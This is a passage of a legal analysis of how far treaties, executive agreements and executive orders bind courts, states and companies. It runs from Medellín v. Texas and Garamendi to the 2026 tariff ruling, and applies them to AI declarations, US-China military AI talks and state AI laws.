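No justice voted to uphold the memorandum. Justice Stevens agreed with the majority that it was not binding, though he called it a "commendable attempt" to get the states to act. The three dissenters would have enforced *Avena* directly and did not decide whether the memorandum was law.

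### Silence or prohibition

Roberts found that the treaties gave the president no authority. He then put the memorandum in Jackson's third category, for acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, though he could have put it in the second. He reasoned that the Senate, by definition, consents to a non-self-executing treaty on the understanding that the treaty will have no domestic effect of its own force. A president who gives it domestic effect acts against that understanding, so the treaty implicitly forbids what Bush did.

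That conclusion depends on the words "of its own force". The Senate may understand that a treaty needs a further step without deciding that the president cannot take it. Roberts read Article 94 of the UN Charter as a commitment to act through the "political branches", and the president heads one of them. As Stevens pointed out, the Senate had attached no declaration of non-self-execution to the Charter, so Roberts inferred from "undertakes to comply" that it had no direct domestic effect, and from that he inferred a ban on presidential action. Evidence of opposition to the president's action was much stronger in the steel seizure case, because Congress had voted against such seizures and provided other remedies. Roberts also relied on what the Senate alone had understood in 1945, although Jackson had written of the will of Congress.

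Justice Breyer placed the memorandum in the "middle range" because Congress had neither specifically authorized nor specifically forbidden it. This is the more natural reading of the Charter, but it probably would not have saved the memorandum. A president acting in that range still needs some power of his own, and congressional silence can only support it. Roberts examined the most likely source, the president's power to settle claims, and found that it did not extend to state criminal cases. He also found no congressional acquiescence, even assuming that acquiescence could support the president's claim.

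The choice of category matters more for later cases, because if a non-self-executing treaty implicitly forbids the president to enforce it at home, even a long practice that Congress had tolerated could not justify enforcement. If the United States ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, most of which is not self-executing, *Medellín* would bar the president from using the convention alone to impose duties on AI companies or displace a state's AI statute. An agency could still act under powers Congress had already given it.

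Roberts's reasoning also has the strange consequence that a treaty promise leaves the president with less power at home than he had before making it. A president who asked Texas courts to reopen these cases for the sake of relations with Mexico, without any treaty, would be acting where Congress had been silent. Once the United States has promised by treaty to comply, the same request conflicts with the implied will of the Senate. Vázquez (2008) argued in *Less than Zero?* that this part of the opinion avoids absurdity only if the treaty holding is also read narrowly. If few treaties are non-self-executing in the strict sense Roberts described, the implied prohibition will rarely arise.

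The Court limited this part of the ruling. In a footnote, Roberts agreed with Breyer that it is hard to believe a president acting under a ratified treaty can never set aside state law. He wrote that the Court was deciding only whether the president could give effect to this judgment under this treaty, and whether any other constitutional power supported the action. Vázquez concluded that we can learn little from the ruling about presidential action to displace state law for foreign policy reasons unrelated to a non-self-executing treaty.

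### Who answers for the breach

Breyer thought that even this limited holding could cause trouble. He asked whether a president would need a special statute each time a treaty required action, such as averting a military threat by exchanging a prisoner held by a state, or securing a foreign consul's right to visit someone under arrest. He accepted that the Constitution must stop presidents from using treaties to bypass Congress whenever they like. But earlier cases gave little guidance on where the limit lies, and he preferred to leave the question "in the constitutional shade from which it has emerged". He warned that his silence did not mean he agreed with the holding.

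Breyer was more certain about the practical effects. He thought the president would have a harder time dealing with Mexico, and that other countries might treat arrested Americans as Texas had treated Medellín. Congress would have to legislate on individual judgments, which it has little time to do. He closed by objecting that the nation might break its word even though the president wanted to keep it and Congress had done nothing to suggest otherwise.

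Charnovitz's main objection in *Revitalizing the U.S. Compliance Power* (2008) was that the ruling may sometimes leave the president and the courts unable to make the country comply with a treaty. Other governments deal with the United States as a single state and hold the president responsible for what Texas does, but the president cannot give orders to the Texas courts. Charnovitz argued that the Court could have read both the Charter and the Constitution differently. Quigley objected that self-execution was the wrong question.

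Monson, who had been one of the lawyers for Texas, defended the limit on the president in *Thoughts on Medellin v. Texas* (2012), drawing on the history of the states' role in treaty ratification. If a memorandum could turn a treaty promise into law, a later memorandum could presumably undo that, and the House of Representatives would have no say in either decision. State judges would have to reopen or close criminal cases depending on who was president.

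The critics are right that the ruling can leave a president unable to prevent a breach. Any country that requires legislation to carry out a treaty runs this risk. It is greater in the United States because the president does not control Congress, and neither runs the state criminal courts. Stevens thought the duty to comply fell on Texas as well as the federal government.

A breach has slight legal consequences abroad. The Security Council has never enforced a judgment of the International Court of Justice and most likely never will, according to Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026) in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*. The consequences are therefore mainly diplomatic, such as a neighbor's reluctance to cooperate or a foreign police force that does not call the American consulate.

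### What the president can still do

Roberts wrote that a president has "an array of political and diplomatic means" to honor a treaty, but cannot make domestic law alone. The later history of the *Avena* prisoners shows how several of these means worked.

The federal government had successfully appealed to a governor before Bush signed the memorandum. Governor Brad Henry of Oklahoma commuted Osbaldo Torres's death sentence five days before the scheduled execution. His reasons included the protection that the Convention gives Americans abroad and a State Department request to consider the country's treaty obligations carefully. A similar request had failed in Virginia in Breard's case. The Oklahoma court later held that Torres had not shown that the missing notice affected the verdict. It did not have to rule on the sentence, which Henry had already commuted.

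A week after the memorandum, the United States withdrew from the protocol in response to the *Avena* ruling, according to the *New York Times* report *US Says It Has Withdrawn From World Judicial Body* (Liptak, 2005). Bush was trying to honor one judgment while preventing other countries from obtaining new ones in the same way. The withdrawal did not cancel the duty to comply with *Avena*.

After the Supreme Court ruled in March 2008, the remaining option was a statute. Members of the House introduced the Avena Case Implementation Act, which went to committee on 14 July. Mexico had meanwhile returned to the International Court of Justice, which on 16 July told the United States to take all measures necessary to prevent executions before the required review. Lawyers for the United States had assured the court that the government would "continue to work to give that Judgment full effect", and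 they mentioned Medellín by name.

Texas had scheduled Medellín's execution for 5 August, and he asked the U.S. Supreme Court to delay it so that Congress could act. The Justice Department knew of the request but filed nothing in support. The Court refused by five votes to four, noting that Congress had only introduced a bill and that neither the president nor the governor had told the Court that legislation was likely. The Court was not surprised by the department's silence, since the United States had always maintained that the missing consular notice did not harm Medellín.

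Stevens, who had sided with Texas in March, now dissented. He wanted to hear from the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer before the Court, while there was still time to avoid a breach. Breyer argued that Congress had not really had four years to consider the problem, because until March its members could reasonably have believed that no statute was needed. Texas executed Medellín that evening. Six weeks later Mexico complained to the international court, in its *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 31 March 2004* (2008), that the United States had failed to support Medellín's requests for a delay.

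A similar case three years later suggests that stronger support from the president would not have saved Medellín. Humberto Leal Garcia, another of the 51, was on death row in Texas for the rape and murder of a 16-year-old girl. On 14 June 2011 Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to give the *Avena* prisoners their hearings. The Obama administration supported it and asked the Supreme Court to postpone the execution until January 2012. The Solicitor General warned of irreparable harm to foreign policy interests "of the highest order", and Mexico warned that the execution would jeopardize its cooperation on extraditions and border security.

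In *Leal Garcia v. Texas* (2011), the Supreme Court again ruled against the prisoner by five votes to four. The unsigned majority opinion said the Court's task was to rule on "what the law is, not what it might eventually be". The Court could not delay an execution because of an "appeal of the President" that made "free-ranging assertions of foreign policy consequences" without a persuasive legal claim. The majority also noted that the administration would not argue that the missing notice had harmed Leal. Texas executed him the same day, 7 July 2011.

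The same five justices made up the majority in 2008, when the president's lawyers stayed silent, and in 2011, when they argued forcefully for a delay. Four justices dissented each time, though two of the 2008 dissenters had retired and been replaced by 2011. Breyer, writing for the dissenters in 2011, proposed waiting only until the end of September. He accused the majority of substituting its own guess about Congress for that of officials who had consulted its members. Congress did not pass the bill, as the majority had guessed.

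The majority's use of congressional inaction is harder to defend. In March 2008 Roberts refused to treat Congress's silence as support for the president's memorandum. In 2011 the majority took the same silence as a sign that Congress did not consider the consequences of a breach serious enough to act. Bills fail for many reasons, including lack of time. But the majority did not need that inference, because under *Medellín* there was no law for the Court to apply until Congress passed one.

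In a 1925 case that Breyer cited in *Medellín*, the Supreme Court recognized that the executive branch can sue to carry out treaty obligations. Gonzales never brought such a suit against Texas over the *Avena* prisoners. A suit would have made the federal government the plaintiff, but a judge would still have needed a rule of domestic law that Texas was breaking.

### The authority behind a directive

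Bush's memorandum would have fared no better as a formal executive order, because no statute, self-executing treaty or constitutional power covered its subject. Roberts did not object to its title or wording, and the Texas court had been ready to treat it as an order. A directive has only as much legal force as its source of authority gives it, and courts have applied the same principle in 2026 to directives issued under claimed statutory authority.

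President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents certain powers over foreign commerce in an emergency. In February the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), by six votes to three, that the act does not authorize tariffs, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Roberts, again writing for the Court, claimed "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" and considered only what the statute allowed. Trump then imposed new 10 percent tariffs under a different statute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Decision Does Little to Check Trump's Unilateral Actions* (2026). The legality of the new tariffs depended on what that statute permits.

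The federal appeals court in Washington reached a similar result in April 2026 on a proclamation about the southern border. A statute lets the president suspend the entry of foreigners. Trump had relied on it to remove people who had already crossed, without following the procedures that immigration law requires or letting them apply for asylum. According to the legal newsletter Executive Functions, Judge J. Michelle Childs wrote that Congress had not meant its grant of power over entry to include such broad power over removal. In July the full court declined to rehear the case.

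Judge Justin Walker disagreed in part. *Does a President Have the Constitutional Power to Remove Aliens*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, recounts that he reasoned that the president has an inherent constitutional power to expel foreigners because he has one to exclude them. The center campaigns for lower immigration, but it thought the majority had the law right. Even Walker agreed that the proclamation was unlawful where it suspended a protection that Congress had made mandatory. A president with some power of his own can go further than Bush could in *Medellín*, though a statute may still stop him.

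A memorandum ordering state courts to enforce the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would have a weaker legal basis than Bush's did. Bush could cite an obligation that the United States owed Mexico under ratified treaties. The Accord creates no such obligation, and the companies' signatures cannot give the president power over state courts.

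## When an executive agreement displaces other law, and when a joint statement does not

Presidents have used executive agreements with other governments to override state law and halt private lawsuits without asking the Senate for a treaty. The Supreme Court upheld these actions in four cases between 1937 and 2003, all about claims for money. The last case, on Holocaust-era insurance, is most similar to the AI pledges because a president's preference for a voluntary industry process overrode a state's disclosure law.

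### Soviet claims in New York

The Soviet government nationalized Russian companies in 1918 and claimed their property abroad. One of these companies, the Petrograd Metal Works, had deposited money with August Belmont, a private banker in New York. The United States did not recognize the Soviet government until 16 November 1933. On that day Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt assigning to the United States the sums Americans owed the Soviet state. Roosevelt replied that he was glad to have these undertakings. This exchange became known as the Litvinov Assignment.

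The federal government then sued Belmont's executors for the deposit. The lower courts dismissed the suit, reasoning that the money was in New York and the state's public policy barred its courts from enforcing a foreign confiscation. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government. Justice George Sutherland treated the recognition, the establishment of diplomatic relations and the assignment as parts of one transaction, which the president could make without the Senate's consent. Although the Supremacy Clause does not mention executive agreements, Sutherland reasoned that every international compact must override state law as a treaty does, because the states have no power over foreign affairs and, for such purposes, "the State of New York does not exist".

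Justice Harlan Stone agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He doubted that New York had any policy against paying, and he found nothing in either letter to suggest that Roosevelt meant to override state law. The Court divided again 66 years later over whether a president must openly state an intent to override state law.

New York's courts read *Belmont* narrowly, which led to a second case over the same letters. The First Russian Insurance Company had opened a New York branch in 1907. The state's insurance superintendent took over the branch's assets in 1925, paid its domestic creditors and had more than $1 million left. New York's highest court told him to pay foreign creditors next and then the company's directors. In *United States v. Pink* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court awarded the money to the United States instead. Justice William O. Douglas explained that unpaid American claims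 had long stood in the way of recognizing the Soviet government. The president, who decides which governments to recognize, had a "modest implied power" to remove that obstacle. Letting New York refuse to honor the Soviet decrees would revive the friction Roosevelt had tried to end.

Douglas noted that Congress had tacitly accepted the settlement in 1939, when it authorized a commissioner to determine American claims against the Soviet Union. He also wrote that state law must yield when it impairs "the policy or provisions" of an international agreement. A policy can cover much more than the provisions that express it, and the insurance case depended on that difference.

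### The Iranian hostages

The agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran displaced private lawsuits and court orders. Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and ten days later President Carter froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. In December the engineering firm Dames & Moore sued for about $3.4 million, which it said Iran's Atomic Energy Organization owed it for site studies for a nuclear power plant. A federal court attached property of Iranian banks to secure any judgment the firm might win.

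On 19 January 1981 the two governments reached an agreement through Algeria, and Iran released the hostages the next day. The United States promised to end all American lawsuits against Iran, cancel the attachments and judgments, and send the claims to binding arbitration before a new tribunal. Carter ordered the transfer of the frozen property. In February President Reagan confirmed Carter's orders and suspended the claims. Dames & Moore had won a judgment by then but could no longer collect on it.

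In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both measures, on different grounds. Cancelling the attachments was easier to uphold because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president "nullify" rights in foreign property and compel its transfer, so Carter was acting with the authority of Congress. The Court held in 2026 that the same act does not authorize tariffs.

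Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, found no statute authorizing the suspension of lawsuits. The emergency powers act covered property but not claims. The Hostage Act of 1868 lets a president use means short of war to free Americans whom a foreign government has wrongly imprisoned, but Congress had passed it in response to countries that refused to recognize the citizenship of naturalized Americans. Rehnquist therefore looked for signs that Congress had accepted the practice of settling claims. Presidents had made at least ten binding settlements since 1952, including one for $80 million with China. In 1949 Congress had created a commission to distribute the proceeds of such settlements, and had amended that statute many times since. Congress had also held hearings on the Iranian agreement without passing anything against it.

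In the steel seizure case, Justice Jackson had counted related statutes against the president, whereas Rehnquist counted such statutes in the president's favor. The two opinions can be reconciled because Truman had ignored the procedures that Congress provided for the same problem, while the claims statutes helped carry out what presidents were already doing.

Rehnquist stressed that the decision was narrow and did not hold that a president could settle every claim, even against a foreign government. One reason the Court upheld the settlement was that it was necessary to resolve a major foreign policy dispute. Claimants also kept a remedy, since any claim outside the tribunal's jurisdiction would revive in American courts.

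### Holocaust-era insurance

The Nazi government seized many life insurance policies that belonged to Jews. After the war, insurers turned away survivors and heirs who lacked documents, sometimes death certificates that nobody had issued in the camps. Class actions against companies that had done business in Nazi Germany reached American courts in the 1990s, and the companies and their governments protested. In July 2000 President Clinton and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder signed the German Foundation Agreement, under which Germany would set up a foundation to compensate victims with 10 billion marks, half from the government and half from companies.

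German companies wanted protection from lawsuits in return. Clinton promised that in each such case the government would tell the court that American foreign policy interests favored the foundation as the only forum. He would not promise that these interests alone were a legal ground for dismissal. The United States also agreed to use its "best efforts" to get state governments to respect the arrangement.

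Claims against German insurers would go through the International Commission on Holocaust Era Insurance Claims. Several European insurers, Israel, survivor groups and the association of American state insurance regulators formed this voluntary body in 1998. It negotiated with insurers for information about unpaid policies and accepted weaker proof than a court would.

California chose compulsion, with a 1999 statute that required any insurer doing business in the state to disclose every policy that it or a related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The state would publish the details in a registry and suspend the license of any insurer that refused to disclose. Stuart Eizenstat, the Deputy Secretary of the Treasury, wrote to the governor and the insurance commissioner that the statute was damaging the international commission and might derail the German agreement. The commissioner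 answered in effect that insurers could disclose, leave California or lose their licenses.

The insurers sued, and an appeals court upheld the statute, but the Supreme Court struck it down 5–4 in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003; opinions on FindLaw).

Justice David Souter, for the majority, accepted that the president may settle wartime claims against companies as well as governments, since the two are often hard to separate in war. He wrote that the case would have been straightforward if the agreements had expressly overridden laws like California's, but they contained no such clause. Souter instead compared California's statute with the president's foreign policy, which he drew from the agreements with Germany, Austria and France and from letters and testimony by officials such as Eizenstat. That policy was to persuade insurers to volunteer money and information, whereas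 California, he wrote, was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves". The state's threats weakened the president's position in the negotiations, and its demand for publication also conflicted with European privacy laws. California and the federal government both wanted insurers to pay survivors, but their methods still conflicted.

He added that the federal government should have the benefit of any doubt, because California's interest was weak. Ordinary state securities laws make all sellers disclose facts to investors, he wrote, but California's statute covered only policies that European companies had issued to Europeans at least 55 years earlier. About 5,600 documented survivors lived in California, out of roughly 100,000 in the country. Congress had not objected to the president's approach and had repeatedly failed to pass bills resembling California's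 statute.

The majority did not settle how much conflict with federal policy a challenger must show. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Court had struck down an Oregon inheritance law because it led state judges to pass judgment on communist governments, even though it conflicted with no federal policy. Souter found a clear conflict in the case before him, so he left open whether a state law can be struck down without one.

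Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, joined by Justices Stevens, Scalia and Thomas. She accepted that an executive agreement can displace state law, but pointed out that in the Soviet and Iranian cases the Court had enforced an agreement's express terms. None of the agreements here mentioned state disclosure laws. The Austrian one contained a promise to make available lists of policyholders public, which does not suggest a policy against disclosure. The Court had never before displaced state law based on statements by individual officials. Ginsburg would have required the president to speak "clearly to the issue at hand".

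She also doubted that the voluntary process deserved such protection. The commission's first five insurers had accounted for little more than a third of the prewar market. By November 2001, the commission had resolved 797 of 77,000 claims. Generali, a large Italian insurer, reportedly held a list of 340,000 names and refused to publish most of it. Survivors could have learned from a public registry that they had a claim to bring to the commission.

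The dissent's reading of the text is stronger. The government promised only its "best efforts" to persuade the states, which suggests that it did not think it had already overruled them. The majority's practical point is harder to answer, since insurers had little reason to join a voluntary scheme that would not protect them from compulsory ones. But a president can provide that protection by writing it into the agreement, and Ginsburg's rule would have required him to do so.

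In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that *Garamendi* and the Soviet and Iranian cases involved a "narrow set of circumstances", the settlement of civil claims with foreign governments or nationals. That description leaves out Souter's broader reasoning about conflict with presidential policy, which the Court has not overruled. A company that invokes *Garamendi* outside claims settlement can still rely on Souter's reasoning, though the state can cite Roberts's narrower description in response. *Zschernig* has also survived, and in 2012 the federal appeals court for the western states relied on it to strike down a California law that gave the heirs of Armenian genocide victims more time to sue insurers.

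### How governments avoid a binding agreement

An American court can treat a document as an international agreement only if the governments intended to be legally bound by it. Diplomats who do not want to be bound usually avoid "shall" and "agree", and write that their governments "intend" or "aim" to do something. They also leave out clauses on entry into force and withdrawal. The State Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), treat such choices as evidence of what the governments intended. Their example of language too vague to bind is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system". Yet some equally general articles of the UN Charter are binding, because the members intended them to be. A title such as "memorandum of understanding" does not determine whether a document is binding.

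A non-binding text gives a judge no rule to apply. The *Charming Betsy* canon does not help either, because courts use it to avoid breaches of international law, and ignoring a political commitment is not such a breach. According to the Congressional Research Service, at least one appeals court has held that the president may also make non-binding commitments to foreign companies, if they are consistent with his domestic powers.

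The reporting duty in the Case-Zablocki Act extends to important non-binding instruments because Congress wanted to see them. The State Department must report every month and publish most of the texts within 120 days of their taking effect. A non-binding instrument qualifies for reporting if it could significantly affect foreign policy, and the department's rules list several signs of this, including an impact on state laws. An instrument also qualifies if the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. In April 2025 the senior minority member of the Senate committee made such a request for the arrangements for detaining people in El Salvador after the United States had removed them. The department supplied the diplomatic notes the next month.

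The duty has wide exceptions. It does not cover non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Under the department's rules, officials who publish the general outcomes of a high-level meeting within 30 days will usually not send them to Congress.

A non-binding instrument does not become binding when the State Department reports it, and a binding agreement stays valid even if the department fails to report it. The rules say that a departure from them gives nobody a right to sue, but the statute itself may give one. The publisher of the legal website Lawfare has sued the department over late and missing publications, and on 31 August 2026 a federal court let the case proceed. If the publisher wins, it will get the documents, but it will not be able to make either government keep the promises in them.

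### Declarations on AI

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in issuing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They recognized that frontier models could cause serious harm, resolved to cooperate on research into the risks, and encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration did not require any government to make developers do anything. An American court could apply its ideas only if Congress enacted them, or if the governments replaced the declaration with an agreement that the president had authority to make and whose terms a judge could apply.

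The *Pax Silica Declaration*, an American-led statement on AI supply chains, is no firmer. The governments that joined it "declare" a shared vision, "encourage" partnerships in areas such as semiconductors and frontier models, and "intend" to cooperate on economic security. The closest they come to a promise is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. The text has no clauses on entry into force, disputes or withdrawal.

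The president could still carry out parts of the Pax Silica Declaration under existing statutes on export controls and foreign investment. If the government blocked a chip sale to a company outside the partnership, the company could challenge the decision in court, and the outcome would depend on what the export statute allows. Government lawyers might cite the declaration to show that the decision served a real foreign policy, but the declaration could not give the government a power that the statute does not.

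The talks between President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China in the autumn of 2026 gave a court even less to apply. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that week that the two governments would hold a regular AI dialogue. The United States had also proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other, but Bessent did not say that China had accepted it.

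The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides described the meeting differently. Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. The American account describes an agreement on military use, while the Chinese account describes a proposal by Xi about AI in general.

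Bessent's wording also narrowed, from "any military decisions" to a "major military operation", in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A spoken promise can be a binding international agreement, and State Department rules require the agency that made it to put it in writing. But both governments must intend to be legally bound, and conflicting accounts of what the presidents settled are poor evidence of that intent. If the understanding is only political, Congress may never receive a text, because the act does not clearly require officials to write down spoken non-binding instruments and the military exemption might also apply. The State Department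 did report an earlier political understanding among several countries on the responsible military use of AI.

Even a signed and binding agreement with China on military AI would rarely matter in an American court. The president commands the armed forces and can order them to keep a human in charge without such an agreement. Few private people would have grounds to sue if he did not. State AI laws do not govern the American military, so the agreement would have no state law to displace.

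### Whether any of these texts could displace a state AI law

None of these undertakings could displace state law as they stand. A company arguing otherwise would find the most support in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's foreign ministry has published. Its signatories "support" policies that promote innovation and investment, and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". If a state required AI developers to publish their safety tests, a developer could argue, following Souter, that the president's foreign policy favors light regulation and that the state was taking a harsher approach.

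The argument would probably fail. Souter began with binding agreements and used officials' letters to interpret them, but the joint statement makes no commitments, so there is nothing to interpret. The presidents in the four claims cases were using a long-established power to settle claims, and no comparable practice supports a presidential power to set the rules for software that companies sell in California. A state also has a much stronger interest in products its residents use today than California had in European insurance policies from before 1945.

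The White House Accord resembles the insurance commission more closely, since the president has again chosen a voluntary process for an industry that a state might prefer to regulate. But its parties are American companies, and the president's power to settle disputes with other countries does not cover arrangements with such companies. Trump's separate order against state AI laws relies on domestic powers.

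If the United States instead made a binding agreement with, say, Britain that both would rely on voluntary audits of frontier models, companies could cite *Garamendi* against a state that imposed compulsory audits. Their case would be stronger if the agreement expressly displaced state law. The state would answer that Roberts had limited *Garamendi* to the settlement of claims, and would probably win unless Congress had authorized the agreement.

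State laws aimed at a particular country's AI are more open to legal challenge. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business with Burma, because Congress had given the president flexible control over sanctions on that country. If a state tried to punish the Chinese government by barring businesses in the state from using any Chinese model, a court could find a conflict with federal statutes on trade with China. It could also apply *Zschernig*, which allows courts to strike down a state law even when no agreement or federal policy contradicts it.

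## What an executive order can command, and whom

A federal official who ignores an executive order can lose their job. A company or state governor usually doesn't have to do anything until an agency acts on the order, and the agency needs its own legal authority to make them comply.

For example, the order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" puts no obligation on private parties and contains no penalty, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). However, Trump posted on 8 October 2026 that the White House considers anyone who still uses "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY". The order also left the statutory definition of artificial intelligence alone, because only Congress can change that.

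### The parts of an order

In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to curb state regulation of AI. Like most executive orders, it opens by claiming authority, but it cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". Other orders name a particular statute, so a court can check whether that statute authorizes them.

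The order then gave the Attorney General 30 days to create a task force whose sole job was to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. Every command goes to a federal official, and none requires a state or a company to do anything.

An executive order affects people outside the executive branch when an official carries it out, for instance by filing a lawsuit or issuing a regulation. A judge reviewing a regulation still checks whether the agency's statute allows it and whether the agency followed the required procedure, such as publishing a draft for comment, because the president's instruction can't substitute for either.

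Order 14365 tells agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". Government lawyers cite such wording to argue that an order cannot be illegal, since it never told anyone to break the law. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that argument in 2002, in a case about labor agreements on building projects. The appeals court for the western states rejected it in 2018, in a case about Trump's order to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration officers. The judges held that only Congress could authorize that condition on the grants, and that a general promise to obey the law could not make the order legal when its plain purpose was to withhold the money.

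The last clause provides that the order does not "create any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone can enforce against the government or "any other person". President Reagan's 1981 order on federal regulation had a similar clause, and presidents now add one routinely.

### When private parties can rely on an order

Courts refused most private attempts to enforce orders even before that clause became common. In 1974 President Ford told agencies to assess the inflationary effect of their major proposals. The Agriculture Department then changed its grades for beef, and meat packers sued, arguing in part that its assessment was inadequate. A trial judge blocked the change. In *Independent Meat Packers v. Butz* (1975), a federal appeals court reversed, calling Ford's order a "managerial tool" for carrying out his economic policies and leaving it to him to correct any flaws in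 the department's work. The appeals court in Washington took the same view in *In re Surface Mining Regulation Litigation* (1980), when the coal industry complained that the Interior Department had issued strip-mining rules without the economic analysis a presidential order required.

A union had more success relying on an executive order in *Old Dominion Branch v. Austin* (1974). Three Virginia letter carriers had declined to join the union, and its newsletter listed them as "scabs" next to a passage attributed to Jack London that called a scab a traitor. They sued for libel under state law, and a jury awarded them a total of $165,000. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award. President Nixon had issued an order giving federal employees the right to organize, and the Court held that it protected heated language in a union campaign, much as federal labor law does in private industry, and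 displaced Virginia's libel law to that extent.

Nixon's order rested on statutes that let the president regulate the conduct of federal employees, and it gave workers rights. Ford's order had no comparable statute behind it and only gave managers tasks. A court asked to enforce an order therefore looks for legal authority and for a sign that the president meant outsiders to rely on it. The modern closing clause is strong evidence that the president did not. Its reference to "any other person" might defeat a union in Old Dominion's position, although the union would be using the order as a defense, which is not quite the same as enforcing a right against somebody.

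An agency's own published rules are a better basis for a lawsuit than an executive order. Joseph Accardi, an Italian who had entered the country without a visa in 1932, asked the government to suspend his deportation. Justice Department regulations left that decision to the judgment of the Board of Immigration Appeals. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had put him on a list of "unsavory characters" to be deported and sent the list to the board before it ruled. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while the regulations were in force. Accardi won only a hearing on whether the list had influenced the board, and he eventually lost because the evidence showed that it had not.

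Under the *Accardi* principle, a regulation binds an agency only until the agency amends it. The principle is also weaker for internal instructions. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), tax agents had recorded a taxpayer without the approvals their manual required, and the Court still allowed the recordings as evidence. An AI developer who gives the government an unreleased model would therefore want the confidentiality rules in a published regulation, which a judge is much more likely to enforce than an agency handbook.

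### The tariff orders and the limits of a statute

People can still challenge in court what officials do under an order, even though the closing clause stops them from enforcing the order itself. The importers in *Learning Resources v. Trump* defeated the tariff orders solely because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize the tariffs.

The government had conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so its case depended on two words in the act, "regulate" and "importation". Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six members of the Supreme Court, said that tariffs are taxes and that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The act lists nine things a president may do, including blocking, prohibiting or nullifying transactions, and none of them raises revenue. Reading "regulate" to include taxing would also make part of the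 act unconstitutional, because the act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing. Roberts added that when Congress delegates power over tariffs, it does so expressly and with limits.

The government replied that the act lets a president compel or prohibit a transaction, and that a tariff falls between the two. Roberts thought a tariff was different in kind. On his reading, a president may use the act to ban all imports from a country but may not charge a dollar to let them in, an oddity Justice Brett Kavanaugh had raised at oral argument. That result is tolerable if one thinks, as Roberts did, that the framers cared more about who could tax than about who could prohibit.

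Three of the six justices, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergencies or foreign affairs. Roberts disagreed, and he thought courts should be skeptical when a president uses an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan and two others found the ordinary meaning of the act sufficient, so the doctrine did not have a majority in this case, though the holding about the act did.

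The Supreme Court's ruling covered tariffs that had already raised more than $130 billion. *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the ruling also removed the statutory authority for the "reciprocal" tariffs on almost every trading partner. Trump had used IEEPA to carry out trade deals. In September 2025, after Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, he issued an order that set a general rate of 15 percent on most Japanese goods and reduced the rate on Japanese cars.

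The justices did not rule on the deal with Japan or any other deal. But the general rate rested on the emergency act, so it lost its legal basis. The reduced rate on cars survived because it rested on the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which expressly refers to duties. Within hours, Trump imposed a replacement tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps the rate at 15 percent, generally requires equal treatment of all countries, and limits the tariff to 150 days unless Congress extends it. Governments that had made concessions for a special rate now faced largely the same tariff as governments that had conceded nothing. Their deals could still matter in diplomacy, but an importer could not go to court to obtain the rate in a deal.

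### Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Presidents have issued three main orders on advanced AI since 2023, and they differ most in how far they reach beyond the government.

| | Order 14110 | Order 14365 | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Biden, October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Trump, December 2025 | Trump, June 2026 |
| Main command | Collect reports from developers of the largest models | Act against state AI laws | Design a review of models before release |
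| Power over outsiders | Defense Production Act | Whatever each agency already has | None claimed |
| Penalty for a developer that does nothing | Possible, under the statute | None | None |

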